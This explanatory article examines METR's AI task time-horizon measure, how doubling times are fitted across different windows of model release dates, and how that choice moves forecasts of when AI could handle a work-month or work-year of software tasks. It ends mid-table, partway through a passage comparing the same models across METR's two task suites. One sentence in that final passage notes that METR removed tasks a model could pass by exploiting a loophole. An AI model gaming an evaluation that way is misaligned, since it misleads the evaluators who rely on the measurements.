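# How stable is the doubling time of AI task horizons, and how does the fit window move forecast dates?

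## Time horizons, doubling times and fit windows

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do in units of human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. It estimates that the horizons of the best models have grown roughly exponentially, from about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Forecasters extend that trend to estimate when AI will be able to do a month's or a year's work. Their forecasts depend on the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. The estimated doubling time varies with the years included in the fit, from about seven months over the record since 2019 to closer to three or four months for models since 2024. That difference can move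 a forecast by years, so it matters whether the faster rate is a real and lasting change.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, and split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies supply most of its funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help testing their models. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It publishes its horizon data and analysis code, so outsiders can refit the trend.

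### Measuring a horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on them. Identifying which of four files is a shell script, one of the shortest tasks, takes three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using only examples to infer the rules, takes 56 minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. METR prefers this to the ordinary mean because completion times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and a single slow worker could dominate an ordinary mean. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no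 successful human runs for them.

The AI model then attempts the same tasks about eight times each, using a scaffold, which is a program that lets the model run commands and read the results. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark to match human performance.

Next comes a curve. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to success against the logarithm of human time:

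p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The steepness β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the task length where p is 0.8 on the same curve, so it is not an independent measurement. With natural logarithms that length is h × e^(−1.386/β), which means the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with that β and a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a one-in-five chance of completing a five-hour task. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the method's limits that improving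 on tasks a model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, because two parameters cannot fit the top and the bottom of the curve separately. The choice of horizon makes little difference to the trend, since the two doubling times Kwa and colleagues reported are 207 and 204 days.

Succeeding "half the time" on tasks of a given length falls between having an even chance at every task and always completing one half but never the other. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new measurements, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

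A horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may run for far less than two hours. Nor does a horizon measure the share of jobs, or of a working day, that AI can take over. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor with no background in the project, and its tasks are self-contained and can be marked by a computer, while most jobs are messier.

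In January 2026, METR replaced the first version of its task suite, TH1, with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). A model's measured horizon depends on the suite used. GPT-5's was 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 minutes on TH1.1.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, METR plots horizons against release dates, keeping only frontier models, meaning models whose measured horizon was higher than that of every earlier release. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the next step is an ordinary least-squares fit of

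log2(horizon) = a + b × (release date in days)

A rise of one unit in log2 is one doubling, so the slope b is the number of doublings per day, and 1/b is the doubling time in days.

Two models are enough to show how the doubling time is calculated. On TH1.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and its Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The ratio is 5.33, and log2 of 5.33 is 2.415, so the horizon doubled 2.415 times in 273 days. That makes b about 0.00885 doublings per day and the doubling time 113 days, a little under four months.

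That number deserves little weight. METR's 95% confidence intervals run from 32 to 106 minutes for the first model and from 170 to 729 for the second. Pairing opposite ends of those intervals gives doubling times from 60 to 400 days. The real uncertainty is much smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks, and a suite that happens to be easy for AI raises both horizons together.

That shared error is also why the slope of the trend is more certain than any single horizon. If every human time in the suite were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, so the whole line would move up by one unit and its slope, b, would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, propagated the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large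 as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the proportional error grew with task length, however, the slope would change.

### Why the fit window is a choice

The fit window is the range of release dates from which models are included in the fit. The choice of window is open to dispute because the models are few and unevenly spaced. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models for six years: three from 2019 to 2022, two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, and seven from 2024 and early 2025.

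In a least-squares fit, points far from the average date affect the slope more than points near it. A fit from 2019 therefore depends heavily on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A fit from 2024 avoids this problem but includes only seven models, released over little more than a year, so each new release can shift the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out between the two Claude models in the worked example, on 7 August 2025, with a horizon of 214 minutes. The doubling time is 89 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 and 188 days from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. Progress may have slowed by half that August, but the error bars are wide enough to explain the difference.

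The models were also built with different techniques. GPT-2 does little more than continue a text. It cannot run in METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues scored it zero on every longer task and measured it on questions that take a person seconds. By 2024 developers were using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, to train models to take many actions in a row, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer. The disagreement over fit windows is about whether such changes in method altered the trend. People who think the newer methods set a new pace will want to drop the early models as evidence about a process that has ended, while people who think new methods arrive every few years, and that the long trend already averages over them, will want to keep the early models.

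METR began with the short window. In *47*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said that the first version of the graph, from December 2024, probably covered only that year's models and had a doubling time of about four months. When the team added models from 2023 to see whether the trend extended backwards, the rate was slower, and Kwa and colleagues concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust. They therefore wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models back to GPT-2, and this longer window gave the seven-month figure.

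### What a change in the doubling time would look like

Statisticians call a series stationary when properties such as its mean and variance stay the same over time. AI task horizons have risen from seconds to hours, so they are not stationary. The dispute is about whether their growth rate, b, is constant. If it is, the doubling time is constant too, and a longer window gives a better estimate of it. If the doubling time is non-stationary, it changes over the period, so b in 2025 differs from b in 2021. A single line through all the years then gives an average of rates that may no longer apply.

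If b had changed, we would expect a run of recent models above the old line, but other things can also produce one. In the table, d is the release date and s is the date of a change.

| Pattern | log2 of the horizon | Doubling time from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around one line | a + b·d, plus random error | 1/b, as before |
| Level shift | a + b·d, plus a fixed jump after s | 1/b, from a higher starting point |
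| Slope change | a + b·d, plus c·(d − s) after s | 1/(b + c), and steady |
| Superexponential growth | a curve that steepens throughout | shorter with every doubling |

A level shift is easy to mistake for a change in slope. Suppose the true doubling time is 200 days throughout, six frontier models appear 120 days apart, and a one-off improvement doubles the horizon between the third and the fourth. A straight line fitted to the six points on a log scale has a doubling time of 140 days, and every model lies within a factor of 1.3 of it. METR puts the usual error on a single horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, so the fit would look normal. A forecaster who extended the line would overestimate horizons from the next model on, because growth would continue at 200 days per doubling.

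If growth is superexponential, the horizon can become infinite on a definite date. For example, if the first doubling takes 200 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 days. Kwa and colleagues think something like this must happen eventually if developers build artificial general intelligence. Such a system could do every task a human expert can, at a given rate of success, so its horizon would be infinite, and a plain exponential never reaches infinity. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish when growth would become superexponential, so it doesn't help determine whether that began in 2024.

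A straight line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon in the original data, but a gently steepening curve is almost indistinguishable from a line over a short stretch. Kwa and colleagues kept to the line mainly because 12 points are too few to support more parameters. They were unsure whether the faster growth since 2024 was more than noise, and called for a formal test. Rein told Filan that fitting separate line segments to 10 or 15 points is "pretty sketchy". He guessed, with very low confidence, that growth was still exponential and had moved to the four-month doubling time.

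## How the fit window sets the extrapolated date

A fitted doubling time becomes a forecast with a little algebra. Suppose a model has a horizon of H₀ on its release date and the horizon doubles every D days. After t days the frontier has reached H₀ × 2^(t/D). Setting that equal to a target horizon H and solving for t gives

extrapolated date = start + D × log2(H / H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, n. The fit window affects the date mainly through D, and n multiplies any error in D. If D is ten days too short, the forecast date is 50 days too early for a target five doublings away and 90 days too early for one nine doublings away. An error in the starting horizon shifts every target date by the same amount. If the true horizon is half the measured one, each date is one doubling time later.

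The original version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives an example starting from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon is eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years to the wait, whereas a starting horizon half as long would add only 0.6 years.

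### One work-month and one work-year

Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, because people do not work around the clock. Using the 730 hours of a calendar month would add 2.1 doublings to the number needed to reach a one-month horizon. They chose a month partly because new employees take roughly that long to become useful, and partly because of an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo. He argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for any task would have to beat humans at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues cautioned that their forecast covers only software tasks, which is a less demanding standard.

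The extrapolation starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025 and has a TH1.1 horizon of 320 minutes. A work-month is 31.3 times as long as that horizon, or 4.97 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 375 times as long, or 8.55 doublings. METR published TH1.1 doubling times for windows that start in 2019, 2023 and 2024.

| Window starts | Doubling time | One work-month | One work-year |
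|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days: July 2028 | 1,680 days: July 2030 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days: September 2027 | 1,118 days: December 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days: February 2027 | 758 days: December 2027 |

The choice of fit window moves the forecast date for AI doing a month's work by about 18 months, and the date for a year's work by about 30 months. The 2024 window's date for a year's work is seven months earlier than the 2019 window's date for a month's work.

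### Starting from the line or from the newest model

These dates all start from one model's measured horizon. A forecaster can also start from the fitted line, which may pass above or below that model. If the newest model's horizon is k times the line's value on its release date, starting from the model gives a date D × log2(k) earlier than starting from the line. When the forecast starts from the line, the fit window affects the date in a second way, because changing the years fitted changes the line's height today as well as its slope.

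METR's own forecasts show the size of the effect. The o1 example above gives September 2029, close to Kwa and colleagues' central estimate of late 2029 from the fitted trend. After OpenAI released o3, the revised paper's central estimate was mid-2029, but starting from o3's 110 minutes and using that paper's doubling time of 207 days, the formula gives December 2028. The half-year gap is nearly one doubling, which suggests that o3's time horizon was almost twice the trend's value.

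The gap can be much larger if growth speeds up for a while and then slows again. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, describes a scenario in which the recent pace of one doubling every 3.5 months turns out to be temporary. Two years at that pace produce 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the older seven-month pace. Growth then returns to seven months per doubling, but with horizons about ten times higher than the old trend implied. A forecast that extends the pre-2024 line and one that starts from the newest model would then use the same doubling time but give dates two years apart for every target. The newest model is the better starting point here. Refitting the line to all the data would close only part of the gap and, as with any level shift, would make the slope too steep.

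The case for extrapolating from the fitted line is that single measurements are very noisy. The clearest example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for it as 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. At 130.8 days per doubling, moving from one end to the other shifts every extrapolated date by 487 days. When both extrapolations start from Opus 4.6, the slowest and fastest windows give work-month dates 410 days apart, so the uncertainty in the measurement matters more than the choice of window. The work-year dates are 797 days apart, so the choice of window matters more there.

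Opus 4.6's horizon is hard to estimate largely because it could do some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures to show where its limit was. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9. It fell because a few failures on very easy tasks had forced the logistic curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

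The same note covers several other choices that seem about as reasonable as METR's own:

- Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes this mostly to the model's strong results on a handful of machine learning tasks, and Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them.
- Adjusting for noise in the human task times lowers it to 7 hours 38 minutes. The longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the range.
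- Doing both lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes.

If horizons double every 130.8 days, starting from the published 12 hours gives a one-month horizon in June 2027, and starting from the noise-adjusted 5 hours 20 minutes gives one in November 2027. METR warned against relying on the noise-adjusted figures because the size of the correction is very uncertain. But most of the alternatives it tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, so a forecast that starts from the newest model is probably too early. There is also a selection effect, because a frontier model is by definition one that set a record, and a lucky measurement makes a record more likely.

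Starting the forecast from the fitted line averages out this kind of luck, but it can't remove errors that all the models share. ErnestScribbler's systematic error in human times, which changes horizons by a factor of 2.3, would raise or lower the whole line by 1.2 doublings. At the middle doubling time, that would move the forecast date by 157 days, whichever starting point the forecaster uses. In a short window, the newest model also strongly affects the slope. If its horizon is too high, the doubling time will tend to be too short, and both errors make the forecast date too early.

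### When the doubling time keeps changing

The formula assumes that D stays constant until the horizon reaches the target. If D changes, the forecaster has to count the doublings in each period separately and add them up. At 3.5 months per doubling, Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would grow to about 1,000 hours, or six work-months, by early February 2028. *METR Time Horizons* gives about the same figure. If the doubling time instead went back to seven months at the end of 2026, the horizon in early February 2028 would be about 270 hours.

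In the simplest form of superexponential growth, every doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time of the one before. If the first takes D₀ days, the time needed for n doublings is

T = D₀ + D₀r + D₀r² + … + D₀r^(n−1)

Multiplying both sides by r and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves

T = D₀ × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Since r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and T can never exceed D₀ / (1 − r). The horizon passes every finite length before that date. Writing T∞ for the limit, the horizon after t days is

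H₀ × (1 − t/T∞)^(−k), where k = ln 2 / (−ln r)

With 10% shrinkage r is 0.9, k is about 6.6, and the limit is ten times the first doubling. Starting again from Opus 4.5, and letting the formula take fractional values of n, the dates are:

| First doubling takes | One work-month | One work-year | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | February 2028 | February 2029 | April 2031 |
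| 130.8 days | May 2027 | January 2028 | June 2029 |
| 88.6 days | November 2026 | May 2027 | April 2028 |

The earliest of these dates has already passed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Those measurements come from the newer TH2 suite, but horizons on the two suites would have to differ by a factor of six for the forecast to have been correct.

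The first row has a different problem, because 196.5 days is an average over many doublings. If doublings have been getting shorter, the current one must already be faster than that. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a doubling ten steps back took 2.9 times as long as the current one. So a forecaster who believes doublings are shrinking should take both D₀ and the shrinkage from the same fitted curve, rather than use the long-window average as D₀.

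Shrinkage also makes the dates less sensitive to errors in D₀, but heavily dependent on r. With 10% shrinkage, the multiplier on an error in D₀ is 5.9 for a work-year instead of 8.55, and it never exceeds 10 for any target. If the first doubling takes 130.8 days, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2033 with 5% shrinkage, June 2029 with 10%, and September 2027 with 20%. September 2027 is also when the horizon would reach one work-month with a constant doubling time. These calculations don't test whether such curves fit the data. Small differences in r are hard to detect over a few noisy doublings, but they move the date when the horizon becomes infinite by years.

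### METR's 2025 extrapolation

In their original forecast, published in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave late 2029 as the central date for an AI with a one-month horizon. The 80% interval spanned about two years, from late 2028 to early 2031. When they fitted the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025, the central date moved about 2.5 years earlier, and half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. Changing the window therefore moved the central date by more than the width of the interval.

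In the revised paper, the long-window interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, and the middle half of the short-window distribution starts in late 2026.

The intervals come from a sensitivity analysis. For each source of noise, the researchers perturbed their data at random 10,000 times, refitted the trend and recorded the date on which it reached 167 hours. They bootstrapped tasks, individual runs and models, drawing new samples from the existing ones with replacement so that some items appear more than once and others drop out. They also varied how the analysis weights related tasks and how strongly it penalizes steep curves, and multiplied every human time by a random factor. Tasks and runs contributed most of the uncertainty. The final interval was fairly narrow because hardly any of the refitted trends were much slower than one doubling every eight months.

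This resampling measures how far the fitted line might have moved if METR had used other tasks, runs or models from the same period. It doesn't measure uncertainty about which period to fit. If the doubling time fell from 200 days to 100 at the start of 2024, each resampled dataset would still mix slow years with fast ones, so the 10,000 dates would cluster around the date implied by an average of the two rates. More tasks and runs would tighten the cluster without moving it closer to the correct date.

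Resampling the models comes closest to testing the fit window, because a draw can leave out early models by chance, but it rarely leaves out all of them. Of the 12 frontier models in the revised paper, five came out before 2024. If each draw picks 12 models at random with replacement, the chance of missing all five is (7/12)^12, or about 16 in 10,000. So the long-window distribution barely includes the short-window forecast, even though many forecasters think the short-window forecast is better.

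The TH1.1 figures have the same gap. METR's bootstrap interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both the 88.6 days measured since 2024 and the 196.5 days measured since 2019. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with that interval gives a one-month horizon between May 2027 and February 2028. The windows starting in 2024 and 2019 give February 2027 and July 2028, respectively, both outside that range.

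Kwa and colleagues wrote that their sensitivity analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether results on their tasks carry over to real work, and that these two account for most of their uncertainty. To include doubt about the window in an interval, a forecaster has to weight each window by how likely it is to describe the coming years, then pool the dates using those weights. Resampling can't supply the weights, so they have to come from evidence about why the rate changed and how past forecasts turned out.

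## Doubling times measured over different windows

METR's headline doubling time fell from about seven months in March 2025 to about 3.6 months in November 2026. The two figures cover different years and models, and partly different tasks, so the drop doesn't show how much progress sped up between those dates.

### METR's estimates in order

The table lists doubling times that METR published or that come from its results file.

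| Published | Task suite | Window starts | Frontier models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TH1 | 2019 | – | about 7 months | – |
| March 2025 | TH1 | 2024 | about 6 | 3 to 5 months | – |
| 2025 (revised paper) | TH1 | 2019 | 12 | 207 days | – |
| January 2026 | TH1 | 2019 | 17 | 195.8 days | 162–223 days |
| January 2026 | TH1 | 2023 | 14 | 165.3 days | 129–211 days |
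| January 2026 | TH1 | 2024 | 12 | 108.9 days | – |
| January 2026 | TH1.1, with TH1 before 2023 | 2019 | 14 | 196.5 days | – |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | 2023 | 11 | 130.8 days | 107–161 days |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | 2024 | 9 | 88.6 days | – |
| Mid-2026 | TH1.1 | 2019 | – | about 188 days | – |
| Mid-2026 | TH1.1 | 2023 | – | about 129 days | – |
| November 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | – | – | about 3.6 months (110 days) | – |

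In its January release, METR counted 17 frontier models on TH1 and 11 on TH1.1. The other January counts are inferred from release dates, since three frontier models came out before 2023 and two in 2023.

*METR Time Horizons* calls the March 2025 estimate of a faster pace "pretty speculative" because it rested on six data points. With so few points, an error in one model's horizon can change the estimate substantially. Suppose six frontier models appear at even intervals over a year, and the fitted doubling time is four months. Doubling the last model's horizon would shorten the estimate to 98 days, and halving it would lengthen the estimate to 160 days. An error of that size is normal for a single horizon, and it alone would produce almost the whole range of three to five months. With ten models spread over two years and a doubling time of 88.6 days, the same error would move the estimate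 only to 84 or 94 days.

After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Five months later, METR's TH1 fit to models since 2024 gave 108.9 days, shorter than either of Greenblatt's yearly figures. This may be because METR had added two strong models from November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. A line fitted to two years can also be steeper than a line fitted to either year alone if horizons jump between them.

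The TH1.1 doubling time for the full record relies partly on TH1 data. Testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on TH1.1 would have required large changes to the program that runs the tests, so METR reused their TH1 horizons and combined them with the new measurements. Those three points have the most influence on the slope, which helps explain why the doubling time came out at 196 days on both suites. METR noted that the combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than the old ones did.

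For models since 2023, changing the task suite shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the oldest models scored lower on the new tasks and some recent ones scored higher. METR described this as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means 26% more doublings per year. The mix of task lengths may also matter, since *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes.

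### Models added during 2026

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its public chart on 20 February 2026. The model came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, 2.25 times as long, which implies a doubling time of about 64 days. Although Cotra works at METR, she did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The TH1.1 task suite has few very long tasks, and many of their human completion times are estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The upper end of the confidence interval is 5.5 times the central estimate for Opus 4.6, compared with 2.3 times for Opus 4.5 on the same suite.

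On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves, which changed its measurements. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives Mythos Preview's horizon as roughly 16 hours. A rise from 12 hours to 16 in about two months corresponds to a doubling time of around 150 days, more than twice as long as for the previous step.

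The fitted trends moved much less than these steps. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* takes doubling times from METR's results file, which by then covered 26 models, the newest from April 2026. The doubling time is about 188 days over the full record and 129 days since 2023, compared with 196.5 and 130.8 days in January. The March correction changed other horizons at the same time, so the new models alone may have changed the doubling times more.

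With Mythos Preview, METR also posted a warning that TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A suite with a ceiling can make growth look slower than it is, since better models all get similar scores near the top. Extending the TH1.1 trend with later models would therefore have been risky. Some recent models also had no measured horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. METR cautions that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, so a "frontier" model is the best of those it measured.

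### The November 2026 figure

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (about 110 days) across TH1.1 and the newer TH2, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This doubling time is almost the same as the January estimate from TH1 for models since 2024, and longer than the 88.6 days from TH1.1.

The 110-day doubling time has to describe recent models, because no sensible fit to the whole record would give that figure. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds in February 2019, and reaching 27 hours from there takes 15.6 doublings. Over seven and three-quarter years, that is one doubling about every 180 days.

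Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 allows a rough check on the recent pace. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings. These took at most 634 days, the time up to the report's publication, so the average was at most 133 days per doubling. At 110 days per doubling, there would have been time for one more. Either a single noisy horizon or a difference in scale between the suites could account for the difference.

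If the window starts at Opus 4.6, progress looks slower than the fast trend. The horizon grew from 12 hours in early February to 27 in November, which is only 1.17 doublings, or about 250 days each. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, one of METR's adjusted estimates, the same period contains 2.34 doublings of about 125 days each. The apparent slowdown therefore depends heavily on one measurement near the top of the task suite's range, where few hard tasks remained. This makes it weak evidence that progress slowed in 2026. For the same reason, the highest TH1.1 horizons are weak evidence of a further speed-up.

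### Why the published figure fell

Most of the fall in doubling time comes from starting the window later. With no new models or tasks added to TH1, moving the start from 2019 to 2023 shortened the doubling time from 196 days to 165, and moving it to 2024 shortened it to 109.

Changing the task suite had a smaller effect. It shortened the doubling time by 20 days for the window since 2024 and by 35 days for the window since 2023, but did not change the full-record figure. These differences are not due to the suite alone, because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1. It left out some models that were no longer available and others that had been far from the frontier.

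Going from TH1 since 2019 to TH1.1 since 2024 shortens the doubling time by 107 days. The changes of window and suite interact, so their shares depend on which we make first. The window accounts for 87 of those days, and the suite for 20, if we change the window first, but the window accounts for all 107 if we change the suite first. The suite's share can reach a third when we count doublings per year, because a 20-day cut adds more doublings per year when the doubling time is already short.

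Newly added models contributed least to the fall in the full-record doubling time. Between the revised paper and January 2026, the TH1 estimate fell from 207 to 196 days as METR added models released during 2025. Some of that drop may come from METR's revisions to old horizons, such as o3's, which went from 110 to 94 minutes on TH1. The 2026 additions and the March correction together cut the full-record figure by another eight or nine days and the figure since 2023 by about two.

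November's 3.6-month doubling time can't be broken down the same way, because both the models and the tasks changed after January. Separating their effects would require estimates for the same models on both TH1.1 and TH2. Still, the new doubling time is no shorter than the one METR had already measured for models since 2024, so the later data support the fast trend but don't show that it sped up.

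### Overlapping intervals and nested windows

In METR's January estimates, the TH1 intervals for the full record and for models since 2023 overlap from 162 to 211 days, and the TH1 and TH1.1 intervals for models since 2023 overlap from 129 to 161 days. The TH1.1 interval since 2023 ends one day below the start of the TH1 interval for the full record. METR gave no intervals for windows starting in 2024, but on both suites the point estimate for that window falls outside the interval for the window since 2023. November's figure of 110 days is just inside the TH1.1 interval since 2023.

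Every model in the window since 2024 is also in the windows since 2023 and 2019, so these overlaps do not show agreement between independent estimates. If Opus 4.5's measured horizon is too high, all three doubling times will be too short.

The effect of nesting on the comparison is easiest to see in an idealized case. Suppose growth has been constant and the errors on different models are independent and equally large. Let b_long be the slope from the long window and b_short the slope from the short one. Least squares then makes b_long the most precise unbiased slope that a weighted sum of the data can give. The gap between the slopes must be uncorrelated with b_long, because otherwise we could add some multiple of the gap to b_long and make it more precise still. It follows that

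Var(b_short − b_long) = Var(b_short) − Var(b_long)

If the standard errors are 3 for the short window and 2 for the long one, the gap between the estimates would have a standard error of 3.6 if they were independent, because their variances would add. With nested windows, it is only 2.2. Someone who checks only whether the intervals overlap could therefore miss a real change in the growth rate.

METR's errors are not independent, because the models share tasks, and its intervals mostly show how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks. TH1.1 also kept 155 of TH1's 170 tasks, though METR edited 53 of them, so we should expect the two suites to agree more closely than two sets of fresh tasks would. TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days falls within TH1's interval, but this is only weak reassurance, as METR pointed out.

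The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including it widens the intervals on the horizons by 14%. METR may also have hired stronger people for its harder tasks, a bias that might alter the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

Comparing periods that don't overlap is cleaner, though still crude. On TH1, horizons doubled about every 200 days from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4, in March 2023, and about every 170 days from that GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Using TH1.1 horizons for the two later models changes these figures to about 220 and 150 days, a much bigger speed-up. Nearly all the difference comes from GPT-4, whose horizon fell from 5.4 minutes on TH1 to 3.5 on TH1.1. A lower horizon for GPT-4 makes progress before it look slower and progress after it look faster. Each value is well within the other's confidence interval, so the size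 of the speed-up is sensitive to an error that METR's tests could easily produce.

### 50% and 80% horizons

METR says the trends in 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, and data over long periods support this. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times for the two that differed by three days. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at a few seconds in early 2020 and four hours for Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is a doubling every 170 to 190 days, depending on what "a few seconds" means, which is close to the 188 days for the 50% horizon over the full record.

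The two trends separated for a while in 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both figures for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
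| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours | about 4 hours | 4 |

From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled every 134 days, but the 80% horizon grew by only 35% in seven months, a doubling time of more than 500 days. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, one reader argued that the 80% trend had returned to its earlier, slower rate after o3 because developers had used up the easy gains from reinforcement learning. Another attributed the gap to noise inflating the latest 50% horizons.

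The noise explanation looks better now. The ratios in the table imply that the steepness β falls from 0.91 for o3 to 0.58 for Opus 4.5, then rises to 1.0 for Mythos Preview. As with Opus 4.6, a few failures on easy tasks could have made Opus 4.5's curve too shallow, raising its 50% horizon and lowering its 80% one. Over the year from o3 to Mythos Preview, both horizons doubled about every three and a half months, whereas the gap between them should have persisted if models had really stopped becoming more reliable.

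That year includes the March correction and a change of suite, from TH1 in the first three rows to TH1.1 in the last. Part of the recovery in the 80% horizon may therefore come from better measurement. Even so, a forecaster in December 2025 who fitted only the models since o3 would have found that the 50% horizons implied progress was speeding up, while the 80% horizons implied it had almost stopped.

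## Whether the tasks, not the models, bend the trend

A model's measured horizon also depends on METR's tasks and the human times assigned to them. If either distorts one end of the scale more than the other, steady progress can look like accelerating progress. The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 shows the risk is real, because METR retested the same models and got a faster trend.

### The same models on two task suites

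To build TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15. It removed or rewrote tasks that had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or that a model could pass by exploiting a loophole. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's release sets old and new horizons, in minutes, side by side for seven of the 14 models it retested:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
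|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
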